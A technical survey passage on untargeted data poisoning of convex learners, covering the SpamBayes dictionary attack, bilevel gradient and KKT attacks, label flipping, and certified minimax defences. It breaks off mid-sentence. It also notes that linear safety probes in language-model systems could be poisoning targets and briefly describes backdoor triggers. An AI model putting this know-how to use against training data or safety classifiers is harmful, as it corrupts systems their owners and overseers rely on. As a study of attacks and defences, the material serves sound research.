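# Untargeted data poisoning of convex learners: how little corrupted data ruins a model, and how the attack is detected

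## What untargeted poisoning is and what the attacker is assumed to control

Many machine-learning systems train on data that outsiders supply, such as emails marked as spam, product reviews, insurance claims or files uploaded to a virus scanner. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of such training data. The attacker does not alter the model directly, but the victim produces a bad model by training on the corrupted data. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker wants to make the model less accurate overall or to keep training from ever converging. This is also called "indiscriminate" or "availability" poisoning.

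Researchers understand untargeted poisoning best for convex learners, such as support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression. For these learners, they can state precisely, as a mathematical problem, how much harm a given amount of bad data can do, and they can sometimes prove the answer.

### The SpamBayes attack

An early demonstration came in 2008 from Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their victim was SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam), then combines the scores of a message's most telling words into a verdict of spam, legitimate or unsure. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the score of a word is

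p_spam / (p_spam + p_legit),

where p_spam is the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and p_legit the same fraction for legitimate messages.

A spammer sends the victim emails that each contain an entire dictionary. The victim files them as spam, which raises the spam score of every word in them. For example, a word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.02. After 101 dictionary emails, it occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score is 0.67. The same happens to thousands of other ordinary words at once.

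Nelson and colleagues added 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000. When the emails used a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails made up only 1% of the messages, but this somewhat understates how much data the attack added, because each email was enormous. Together, 204 of the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

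Papers state the amount of poison in two ways. The poisoning budget, ε, is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, here 101/10,000 or 1.01%. The poisoned share of the mixed dataset is ε/(1+ε), here 1.00%. The two are nearly equal for small budgets, but a budget of 30% corresponds to a share of 23%.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later reported results for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination. An unpoisoned filter classified 97% of legitimate mail correctly. After the Usenet attack, it classified 47% correctly, marked 24% as spam and labelled the rest unsure. It caught more spam, 99% against 80%, but failed to recognise so much legitimate mail that it became useless to its owner.

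### How untargeted attacks differ from other poisoning

The usual vocabulary comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which classifies attacks on learning systems partly by the harm they do. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the system, such as an intrusion that a network monitor classes as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many false positives (harmless items blocked) and false negatives (hostile items let through) that the system becomes effectively unusable. By 2010 Barreno and colleagues had slightly reworded the definition of an availability attack to one that causes denial of service, usually through false positives.

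Attacks also differ in how specific the attacker's aim is. Nelson and colleagues also built a "focused" attack, in which the spam contains words that the attacker expects in one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages. This is an availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail, but it is also targeted. Later papers often use "availability" to mean only indiscriminate attacks, which is a reason to call those "untargeted" instead.

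Researchers now recognise several poisoning goals narrower than the untargeted one. An instance-targeted attack makes the model misclassify one known input without affecting the rest. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) describes subpopulation attacks, which raise the error rate on a defined group within the data. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Backdoor attackers must control some of the inputs at the time of use as well as training data, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, finds that no other class of attack requires both.

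Planting a backdoor can take much less poisoned data than lowering a model's overall accuracy. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a single poisoned example can with high probability plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The trigger can use a feature that barely appears in ordinary data, so few clean examples counteract the poison. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to outweigh the influence of the clean examples.

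Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare untargeted poisoning to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic so that legitimate users can't use it, without stealing or altering anything. The untargeted poisoner likewise gains no particular wrong answer, but benefits from how people respond to the damage. For example, the owner of a poisoned spam filter switches it off and then sees the advertisements it would have blocked. Ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal such broad damage.

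It is unclear whether many real attackers want to carry out untargeted poisoning. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, grant that targeted and subpopulation attacks may be closer to realistic aims. Like Steinhardt and colleagues, they study untargeted attacks because these interfere with the basic statistical properties of learning. Such attacks measure how much a learner's overall performance depends on uncorrupted data.

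### Training as loss minimisation

A linear classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers called features, and computes a score s = w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. It predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Training means choosing the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples.

Counting mistakes is a natural way to judge the weights, but the count is hard to minimise because it stays flat under most small changes to them and then jumps. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimise and is large when the score s disagrees with the label y. Three surrogate losses recur throughout the poisoning literature. In the table, the product ys is positive when the prediction is right, and the last two columns show how much one example adds to the loss when its prediction is right or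 wrong by a wide margin.

| Loss | Formula | Typical learner | ys = 5 | ys = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − ys) | support vector machine | 0 | 6 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−ys)) | logistic regression | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| Squared | (s − y)² | linear regression | 16 | 36 |
| Error count, for comparison | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | | 0 | 1 |

Most of the attacker's influence comes from the surrogate loss being unbounded. A single example can add at most 1 to the error count, but if the model fits it badly, its surrogate loss can outweigh that of many well-fitted examples, and the learner will change the model to fit it better.

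In practice the learner minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights:

(1/N) · Σ loss(w, b; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖².

The second term is called regularisation, and λ sets its strength. Barreno and colleagues proposed it as a defence in 2006. They argued that an adversary has less influence over a learner that depends less on fitting the data exactly. The drawback they noted is that clean data also have less influence.

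All three surrogate losses are convex functions of w and b. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is a global one. A suitable penalty can also make the loss strongly convex, in which case it has exactly one minimiser.

The attack happens before training and affects the model only through training, so the attacker has to predict which model the victim will get. If the loss has a unique minimum, that model depends only on the data and the loss. The starting point, the order of the examples and the choice of software make no difference once training has converged, so the attacker can test the attack in advance by running the same training. With a neural network, by contrast, two training runs on identical data can end at different parameters.

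Suppose a linear regression without a constant fits a slope w to 1,000 clean points, and that Σx² and Σxy over those points both equal 1,000. Setting the derivative of the squared loss to zero gives w = Σxy / Σx², so the clean slope is 1. If the attacker adds one point at x = 100, y = −100, the sums become 11,000 and −9,000, and the slope becomes about −0.82. This one point reverses the sign of the slope, and the attacker can calculate the new slope exactly before the victim retrains.

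However, convexity does not make the attacker's problem easy, because the loss is convex in the model's parameters for fixed data, and the attacker changes the data.

### Where convex learners are in use

Much of machine learning has moved on to deep networks, but linear models are still used where people want predictions that take little computation or are easy to interpret. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes logistic regression and its relatives as still dominant in estimating the probability that a borrower defaults. However, in *AI's impact on banking*, from a newsletter of the European Central Bank's supervisors, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) found that 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection relied mainly on decision trees. Both findings can be true, because the supervisors had selected banks that reported using AI, and it was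 unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

A less familiar target is the database index, which tells a database where to find a record. A "learned" index replaces part of the usual search structure with a model that predicts a key's position in sorted order. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) explain in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* that many such indexes use linear regression for the final prediction. Poisoned keys make the predictions worse, so the database has to search further around each predicted position and queries slow down, which is close to a literal denial of service. Sato and colleagues gave the first proof that, for this one-variable regression, the most damaging single key always sits next to an existing one. They also showed that adding the most damaging key one at a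 time is not always the best way to place several.

The largest new use of convex learners may be inside language-model systems. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags harmful requests. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed. The simplest probe they describe averages the activations over a prompt and applies one linear layer trained with the logistic loss, which is ordinary logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. Their benign examples include redacted user traffic, the kind of channel a poisoner would need.

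The probe eventually selected has attention heads and a nonlinear layer, so guarantees for convex learners do not cover it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is closer to the linear case. It uses a linear probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and this probe could serve as a low-compute first stage in a chain of safety classifiers.

### The game between attacker and defender

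Most of the theory uses a game that Steinhardt and colleagues set out in 2017:

1. A clean training set of n examples comes from the true distribution of the data.
2. The attacker looks at it and adds εn poisoned examples.
3. The defender discards every example outside a feasible set, then trains on what remains.
4. Both sides judge the resulting model by its loss on fresh, clean examples. The attacker wants this loss high and the defender wants it low.

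The damage an attacker can do depends in large part on the feasible set. Some of its limits come from the application, since a pixel value may have to lie between 0 and 1, and others come from the defender's filter. Steinhardt and colleagues call a defender who trains on everything "doomed to failure", because a single unrestricted point can sometimes move the model arbitrarily far. In the regression above, if the feasible set confines x and y to values between −3 and 3, the most harmful single point moves the slope from 1 to 0.98 instead of −0.82. Sato and colleagues similarly require poisoned keys to lie between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, because anything outside that range would be an outlier that is trivial to remove.

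Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything, including the clean data, the loss function, the training procedure and the filter. Suya and colleagues conceded in 2020 that this may be unrealistic in many settings. Researchers assume it anyway, partly because of the cryptographic principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Barreno and colleagues add that overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one. A proof that limits the damage a fully informed attacker can do also covers every less informed attacker, but a successful attack by a fully informed attacker is much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

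An attacker who knows little about the victim's model can still do damage. NIST lists the SpamBayes attack among those by fully informed adversaries, but the original paper describes a weaker attacker, who sends dictionary emails and needs to know little more than which language the victim reads. An attacker with partial knowledge can build poison against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one.

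Studies also differ in what they let the attacker do to the data:

- *Adding points* is the standard assumption. Systems constantly take in new data from outsiders, whereas changing stored data generally requires breaking into the system first. In the least restricted version the attacker chooses both the features and the label of each new point.
- *Flipping labels* leaves the features alone and changes only the class. It takes little knowledge, but NIST warns that an attacker may need a large percentage of the data to lower general accuracy this way.
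- *Clean-label* attacks are the reverse, with the attacker choosing the features and somebody else the label. This fits malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software decides what to call it. The SpamBayes attack is similar in spirit, since the attackers wrote the message bodies freely while the label was always "spam".
- *Altering or deleting existing points* gives the attacker the most power and demands the most access.

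An attacker who can only add points can sometimes change the labels of clean points too. In a learned index, for example, a key's label is its rank in sorted order, so inserting one key raises the label of every larger key by one.

"Unlearnable examples" are sometimes also called availability attacks, but they assume an attacker who may modify up to the whole training set, as Suya and colleagues noted in 2023. In a typical use, someone protects the photographs they publish by adding faint perturbations, so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful about normal photographs. Because there is no clean majority in this setting, results about unlearnable examples don't show how small a corrupted minority can ruin a model, and they are of little use for understanding attacks limited to a few per cent of the data.

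### Two forms of the question

Given this game, one can fix the budget and ask for the most damage, or fix the damage and ask for the smallest budget.

Both questions can be answered exactly for the small regression. Suppose the feasible set again limits x and y to values between −3 and 3, and the attacker adds 30 points, a budget of 3%. The attacker lowers the slope most by placing all of them at x = 3, y = −3, which reduces it from 1 to 0.57. Now suppose the attacker wants a slope of zero or below, so that the model loses the relationship entirely. The sum Σxy starts at 1,000 and each poisoned point can lower it by at most 9, so the smallest number of points that works is 112, or 11.2% of the clean data. Adding the penalty (λ/2)·w² would shrink the slope but leave the count at 112, which suggests some caution about regularisation as a defence.

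Real problems have thousands of features and a loss that no simple formula minimises, and for these problems the two forms have led to different methods. With a fixed budget, researchers search for the dataset that maximises the victim's test loss. Suya and colleagues define an optimal attack this way in their 2023 paper. They count an attack as effective only if it raises the error rate by more than the poisoning ratio, so an attack with a 3% poisoning ratio must lower accuracy by more than three percentage points.

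Researchers who fix the amount of damage in advance usually choose a target model with the desired faults and ask how few poisoning points will make training produce it. In 2020, Suya and colleagues derived a lower bound on that number for a given target model. Many different models can be equally inaccurate, and some may take far fewer points to produce than others, so a high bound for one target does not prove that the same loss of accuracy requires many points.

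Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993, as Barreno and colleagues recount, that an attacker who controls at least e/(1+e) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of e. This share corresponds to a budget of ε = e, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. One poisoned example per hundred clean ones is therefore enough to rule out any general guarantee of 99% accuracy. The theorem concerns the worst case over all data distributions, so it does not determine how a particular learner fares on a particular dataset.

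## Poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem

To find out how a particular learner fares on a particular dataset, researchers search for the most damaging poison they can construct. With the budget fixed, this is one optimisation problem inside another:

- *Outer level (the attacker):* choose εn poisoned points D_p from the feasible set to maximise L(θ̂), the loss on clean test data.
- *Inner level (the victim):* θ̂ is the value of θ that minimises J(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), the training objective on the clean points D_c and the poisoned points together.

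Here θ stands for all the model's parameters (the weights w and the constant b), and J is the average surrogate loss plus the penalty on large weights. Most papers call such a problem "bilevel". Evaluating even one candidate set of poison requires training a model on it.

L is also a surrogate loss, for the same reason as in training. Attackers usually optimise against their own clean "validation" data, and researchers then measure the damage on separate test data. The same structure covers narrower goals. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the outer maximisation becomes a minimisation in a targeted attack.

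### Why a convex learner does not make the problem convex

Take the regression with 1,000 clean points and a clean slope of 1. Suppose the attacker adds one point with y = −3 and may place it anywhere from x = −3 to x = 3. The victim's slope is then

w(x) = (1,000 − 3x) / (1,000 + x²).

If the test data have the same averages as the clean training data, the squared loss on them exceeds its minimum by (w − 1)².

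The victim's problem has one parameter and one minimum, but the attacker's objective has two peaks. One is at x = 3, where the fitted slope falls to 0.982. The other is near x = −1.5, where the fitted slope rises to 1.002 because the point (−1.5, −3) lies on the line of slope 2 through the origin. The added loss at x = 3 is about 60 times larger than at the other peak. An attacker who starts between −3 and 0 and keeps moving the point in whichever direction raises the loss will end up at the lower peak.

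The attacker's problem is non-convex for two reasons. The trained parameters are a nonlinear function of the poisoned features, even when the loss is quadratic. The attacker also maximises a convex loss, which can have a separate local maximum at every corner of the feasible set. For an image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, that set has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes two-level problems as non-convex and, in general, intractable to solve exactly.

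### The gradient of the damage

Most attackers therefore settle for gradient ascent. The attacker computes the gradient of the test loss with respect to a poisoned point, moves the point slightly in the direction that raises the loss, returns it to the feasible set if it has left, retrains the model and repeats. The label stays fixed because it is discrete and can't be changed in small steps.

The difficulty is that the test loss depends on a poisoned point x_c only through the trained parameters, and there is usually no explicit formula for those. But the attacker does know one equation that they satisfy:

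1. At the minimum of the training objective, its gradient is zero: ∇_θ J(θ̂, x_c) = 0.
2. When x_c moves, θ̂ moves with it so that this equation stays true. Differentiating the equation with respect to x_c gives ∂²J/∂θ∂x_c + H · ∂θ̂/∂x_c = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the parameters.
3. If H is invertible, as it is for a smooth, strongly convex objective, then ∂θ̂/∂x_c = −H⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂θ∂x_c.
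4. Let g be the gradient of the test loss with respect to the parameters. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂x_c = −gᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂θ∂x_c.

The factor g is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the test loss fastest. The last factor describes how the poisoned point's pull on the parameters changes as the point moves, and H⁻¹ converts that change in pull into movement of the parameters. The same pull moves the parameters much further in directions where the training objective is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply. The most useful moves of the poisoned point therefore pull the parameters in a direction that the training data barely constrain but that affects the test loss. Regularisation adds λ to the curvature in every direction, which reduces the movement.

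In the regression, a poisoned point at x = 1, y = −3 gives a slope of 0.996. Leaving out constants that cancel, H is Σx² = 1,001 and the last factor is 2wx − y = 4.99. The slope therefore falls by about 0.005 (4.99/1,001) per unit that the point moves to the right. Differentiating w(x) directly gives the same answer.

With p parameters, inverting H takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². Koh and colleagues avoid the inversion by solving the linear system Hv = g with an iterative method that needs only products of H with vectors. Even so, their gradient attack was too slow to run on a set of film reviews with 89,527 features.

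The hinge loss causes a separate problem. It consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and only the penalty contributes to H. The formula then treats every direction as equally easy to move in, which makes it unreliable. Koh and colleagues replace the hinge with a smooth function, δ · log(1 + e^((1 − ys)/δ)), which approaches the hinge as δ shrinks.

### One poisoned image against a support vector machine

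In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov computed a gradient for the hinge loss without smoothing it. They used the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend "the gradient is zero" to minimisation under constraints. Each inequality constraint gets a non-negative multiplier. At a minimum of the objective, its gradient balances the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers. All the constraints hold, and any inequality that holds strictly has a multiplier of zero. In a convex problem, any point that satisfies these conditions is a global minimum, so an attacker can replace "the victim trains to the minimum" with a list of equations and inequalities.

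For a support vector machine, the conditions divide the training points into three groups. Each point has a multiplier α between 0 and C, where C weights the losses relative to the penalty, so a large C means weak regularisation.

| Position of the training point | Multiplier α |
|---|---|
| Right side, beyond the margin (ys > 1) | 0 |
| Exactly on the margin (ys = 1) | between 0 and C |
| Inside the margin or on the wrong side (ys < 1) | C |

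The SVM's trained weights are w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the multiplier αᵢ is zero for points beyond the margin, so those points have no influence on the weights. As long as no point moves between the groups on, inside and beyond the margin, a small movement of the poisoned point changes the multipliers smoothly, and a system of linear equations gives the change. Biggio and colleagues therefore moved the point in tiny fixed steps and updated the solution after each. They started from a copy of a training point with its label flipped, and stopped when a step no longer raised the validation loss noticeably. With a linear classifier, the loss can grow without limit as the point moves away, so they also confined each of the point's features to a fixed range.

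Their main test trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0. Each classifier trained on only 100 images. The attacker optimised the poisoned image against 500 more, and the test set had about 2,000 images per digit. In the runs they present in detail, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the mislabelled starting image, so most of the damage came from the optimisation. The optimisation also changed the image visibly. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it looked more like a 1.

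This is a budget of only 1%, but the classifier was unusually vulnerable. It had 784 weights and 100 training examples, so the clean data hardly constrained the model in many directions. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned points and averaged over many random samples, the error grew steadily with the amount of poison, but it varied a lot between samples. They also let the attacker choose the label, though they pointed out that in spam filtering the users decide the labels.

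### Machine teaching and the cost of altering data

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turned this approach into a general framework. Machine teaching is the study of how to design the best training set for a learner when the teacher already knows what the learner should conclude. Mei and Zhu treat the attacker as such a teacher, who wants to minimise

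risk(θ̂) + effort(D, D₀),

where D₀ is the original training set, D is the altered one and θ̂ is the result of training on D. The risk measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The effort measures how much the attacker has changed the data, so it puts a price on poison where the usual game sets a limit, although the framework allows a limit as well. In their examples the attacker edits existing points instead of adding new ones.

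They replace the inner problem with its KKT conditions, which gives a single optimisation constrained by equations, and then differentiate those equations as in the derivation above. The method requires a convex learner and values that can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so it can alter features and numerical targets but not class labels.

In one test, a support vector machine predicted the quality of 1,600 wines from 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted it to rely almost entirely on alcohol content. The optimised attack achieved this with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simple alternative. In another test, the attacker made a logistic-regression spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word from every email.

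How the attacker measures effort can completely change the attack. Mei and Zhu fitted a line to the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. The line falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by altering the recorded numbers. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort tilts the whole series slightly, and no year has to change by more than about 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, it alters only the final year, by about 170 days, which anyone looking at the data would notice.

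The lake attack has an exact solution because, with the years fixed, the slope is a linear function of the recorded days. Attacks on features lack this property. Mei and Zhu nevertheless stated that their attack on the support vector machine was a convex problem, which would have guaranteed that gradient descent finds the best attack. Steinhardt and colleagues report in a footnote that Mei and Zhu have since told them this is incorrect. The problem is not convex because the equations that stand in for training contain products of the altered features and multipliers that depend on those features. The attacks that Mei and Zhu computed for this learner may therefore be only local optima.

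### Differentiating through the training steps

The implicit formula assumes that training has reached the exact minimum. In practice, training stops early, and with neural networks it may never get close. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption by differentiating through the training steps.

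Suppose the victim runs T steps of gradient descent, θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇J(θ_t), where η is the step size. The attacker starts from the final parameters, sets v to the gradient of the test loss there, and works backwards. At each step the attacker

1. adds −η · vᵀ · ∂²J/∂θ∂x_c to a running total, which accounts for the poisoned point's influence on that step;
2. replaces v with (I − ηH)v, where I is the identity matrix, which carries the gradient back past the step;
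3. recovers the previous parameters by undoing the step.

The third operation saves the attacker from storing every intermediate set of parameters. At the end, the running total is the derivative of the test loss with respect to the poisoned point. If training has converged and the step size is small enough, the total approaches the value given by the implicit formula, because η · Σ(I − ηH)ᵏ, summed over all k ≥ 0, equals H⁻¹. The attacker never has to invert H, and 60 to 200 training steps were enough in the experiments.

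On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, the attack raised the error of logistic regression to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of a small neural network reached 25%. Poison built against one linear learner worked about equally well against another. On all ten MNIST digits, the error of logistic regression almost doubled when fewer than 6% of the training images were poisoned.

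Muñoz-González and colleagues refer to deep learning in their paper's title, but their attack only slightly raised the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, whose Hessian would have about 200 billion entries. They trained the network on 1,000 clean images and 10 poisoned ones. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to just 2.1%.

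### Flipping labels

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that label flipping has the advantage of leaving no strange-looking artefacts that might alert the victim. However, finding the most damaging flips is still hard. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200, and *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) classifies the problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

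One shortcut avoids the nesting by looking for a set of flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly but some new classifier fits well. The attacker chooses the labels to make the new classifier's loss low relative to the original's, and training also makes that loss low, so both levels minimise the same quantity and merge into one problem. The attacker then allows fractional flips, alternates between improving the classifier and improving the flips, and finally flips the labels with the largest fractions. This method only approximates the attacker's goal, since a classifier that fits the flipped labels well does not necessarily have the highest error on clean data.

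Xiao and colleagues compared several such methods on artificial data with 200 training points. The largest effect they highlight came from a greedy search that builds up groups of label flips. With 20 flips, it raised the test error of a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. Such a kernel lets the boundary between the classes bend, and they suggest that this flexibility can make label flips more harmful.

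Many of these searches retrain the classifier for every candidate set of flips. *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation by first using the gradients of a separate model to select a smaller pool of promising points. It then flips random subsets of the pool, retrains after each set of flips and keeps the most damaging set.

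Label flipping looks much weaker when the defender filters the data. Steinhardt and colleagues tried adding copies of clean points with the opposite label, keeping only those that would pass the filter, and found this attack far weaker than optimised ones.

### Is the two-level problem needed for linear classifiers?

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker needs to solve the two-level problem to poison a linear classifier. Their alternative ignores the victim's training. The attacker picks two classes and places points labelled as one class where examples of the other are densest, so that no straight boundary can separate the classes any more. The attacker estimates the density from a separate sample of data and moves each poisoned point towards higher density. Each point is a weighted combination of a few real examples, which reduces the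 number of values to optimise from 784 to 15 for MNIST digits, and from 3,072 to 30 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs.

They compared this heuristic with Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines and with a similar gradient attack on logistic regression. The heuristic did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. It was also far faster. The table gives the time to generate 100 poisoned digits or 75 poisoned photographs, with C = 1.

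| Victim | Images | Two-level attack | Density heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | digits 4 and 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Support vector machine | frogs and ships | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression | digits 4 and 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression | frogs and ships | 16,851 s | 9 s |

In the last row, the gradient attack took 4.7 hours to do what the heuristic did in nine seconds. The gradient attack's running time grew steeply with the number of features, while the heuristic's hardly changed.

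These results show that an attacker with little computing power and no access to the training set can do as much harm to a linear classifier as the standard gradient attacks. They don't show that the heuristic is close to the worst possible attack. The gradient attacks only find a local maximum, although Cinà and colleagues describe them as solving the two-level problem exactly. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the points that maximise the victim's loss lie far from the dense region that the heuristic chooses. The timing experiments also used a lot of poison, 20% of the mixed dataset or a budget of 25%, and restricted the poisoned points only to the valid range of pixel values. The comparison could change with a small budget or a filter.

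### When a gradient attack fails

Gradient attacks often stop at poor local optima. When Steinhardt and colleagues ran one against filtered image data, it did clearly less damage than their own attack and seemed to get stuck. Implementation details also matter. Koh and colleagues attacked a support vector machine trained on the Enron email dataset, where its error rate is normally 3%. With a 3% poisoning budget and a defender who removed suspicious points, the basic gradient attack could not push the error above 10%. Against the same victim, with the same data and budget, they raised the error above 20% by smoothing the hinge loss, concentrating the poison at two locations and rounding word counts to whole numbers more carefully. They also developed a "KKT attack", which is less prone to getting stuck because it first chooses a bad model and then solves for poisoned data that would produce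 it.

The methods that maximise damage also require a budget set in advance. To find the smallest amount of poison that causes, say, a 10% error rate, a researcher would have to repeat the search at one budget after another. If the search failed with a 2% budget, a better choice of points might still reach that error rate with the same budget.

For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence that a learner is robust. The improved gradient attack of Koh and colleagues, with a budget of 30%, raised the error rate in telling 1s from 7s by 7.5 percentage points. Steinhardt and colleagues had already raised it by 39 points at the same budget, with an attack built on a minimax relaxation of the problem. Koh and colleagues could not say whether their attack had started from a bad position, used the wrong step size or run into a limit of gradient methods. Someone who had tried only the gradient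 attack would have concluded that the classifier stays fairly accurate even when nearly a quarter of its training data is poisoned.

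## The worst case as a convex minimax problem

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, so a defender would like a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Steinhardt and colleagues derived such a limit in 2017 by changing what the attacker maximises. In the two-level problem, the attacker wants a high loss on clean test data, while the victim minimises the loss on the mixed training data. If the attacker instead maximises the same loss that the victim minimises, the problem becomes a game with a single payoff, which is much easier to analyse.

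### From test loss to minimax loss

They get to a single payoff in three steps:

1. *From test data to clean training data.* They replace the loss on fresh examples with the average loss on the n clean training examples. This is an approximation, and it can fail if the model overfits.
2. *From clean data to mixed data.* They add the loss on the poisoned points. This gives a true upper bound, because a loss is never negative.
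3. *Ignoring the clean points lost to the filter.* They let the defender train on all the clean data, although a real filter would discard some of it. This is again an approximation, and a reasonable one if the filter does not remove clean points that matter.

The victim now minimises exactly what the attacker maximises. The worst test loss is therefore, approximately, no more than the minimax loss

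M = max over D_p in F, min over θ, of (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y),

where F is the feasible set, ℓ is the surrogate loss and the sum runs over the clean and poisoned points together. The sum is divided by the number of clean points, so each poisoned point counts as much as a clean one.

The error in the first step has a known limit. If the weights have length at most ρ and the inputs have length at most R, then with probability 1 − δ the training and test losses differ by at most

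ρR · (√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

This holds for all such models at once, which matters because the attacker influences which model the victim learns. A defender who keeps the weights small enough for the size of the dataset can therefore rule out attacks that exploit overfitting.

The third step has no such formula. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker might place poison so that the filter discards especially useful clean points, an attack the minimax loss does not cover.

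### Letting the attacker move second

In M, the attacker chooses the poison first and the learner responds. Suppose instead that the learner commits to a model first and the attacker chooses the poison after seeing it. Moving second cannot hurt the attacker, so the resulting value is at least M.

It is also much easier to compute. When θ is fixed, the poisoned points no longer interact, and each simply adds its own loss to the total. The attacker does best by putting all εn points at the one feasible location where the loss is largest. This gives

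M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over the clean data + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) over F.

U is convex in θ because the loss at each point is convex in θ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds for any feasible set, even one made of isolated points, such as documents with whole-number word counts. The attacker's choice of features, which made the two-level problem non-convex, now appears only in the smaller problem of finding the worst point for a given model. That problem can still be hard for some feasible sets.

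U(θ) is an upper bound on M for every θ, so a defender who stops minimising early still has a valid bound. In 2023, Suya and colleagues used this property to derive a simple bound by setting θ to the best model for the clean data. They noted that another model might give a tighter bound.

The regression with a clean slope of 1 shows where the bound is tight and where it is not. Suppose again that x and y must lie between −3 and 3 and that the attacker has a budget of 3%. Let c be the average clean loss at slope 1. For any positive slope w, the point x = 3, y = −3 has the largest squared loss, 9(1 + w)², so

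U(w) = c + (w − 1)² + 0.03 · 9(1 + w)².

This is smallest at w = 0.57, where it equals c + 0.85. If the attacker places 30 points at (3, −3), the learner chooses this slope and its loss on the mixed data is also c + 0.85. The attack reaches the bound, so the attacker gains nothing here by moving second.

However, the clean loss has risen by only 0.18. The other 0.67 is the loss on the poisoned points, which a line of slope 0.57 fits badly. All the slack comes from adding the poison's loss in the second step. That step is tight only if the victim fits the poison well.

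Changing the order of play can loosen a bound. Sato and colleagues make the same exchange in their upper bound for learned database indexes, and they give it as one of two reasons the bound is loose. The other is that they let the attacker insert the same key more than once.

### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

To minimise U, Steinhardt and colleagues use an online learning algorithm, which updates its model after each of a series of losses without knowing what the next will be. The algorithm runs for εn rounds, one for each poisoned point. In each round it

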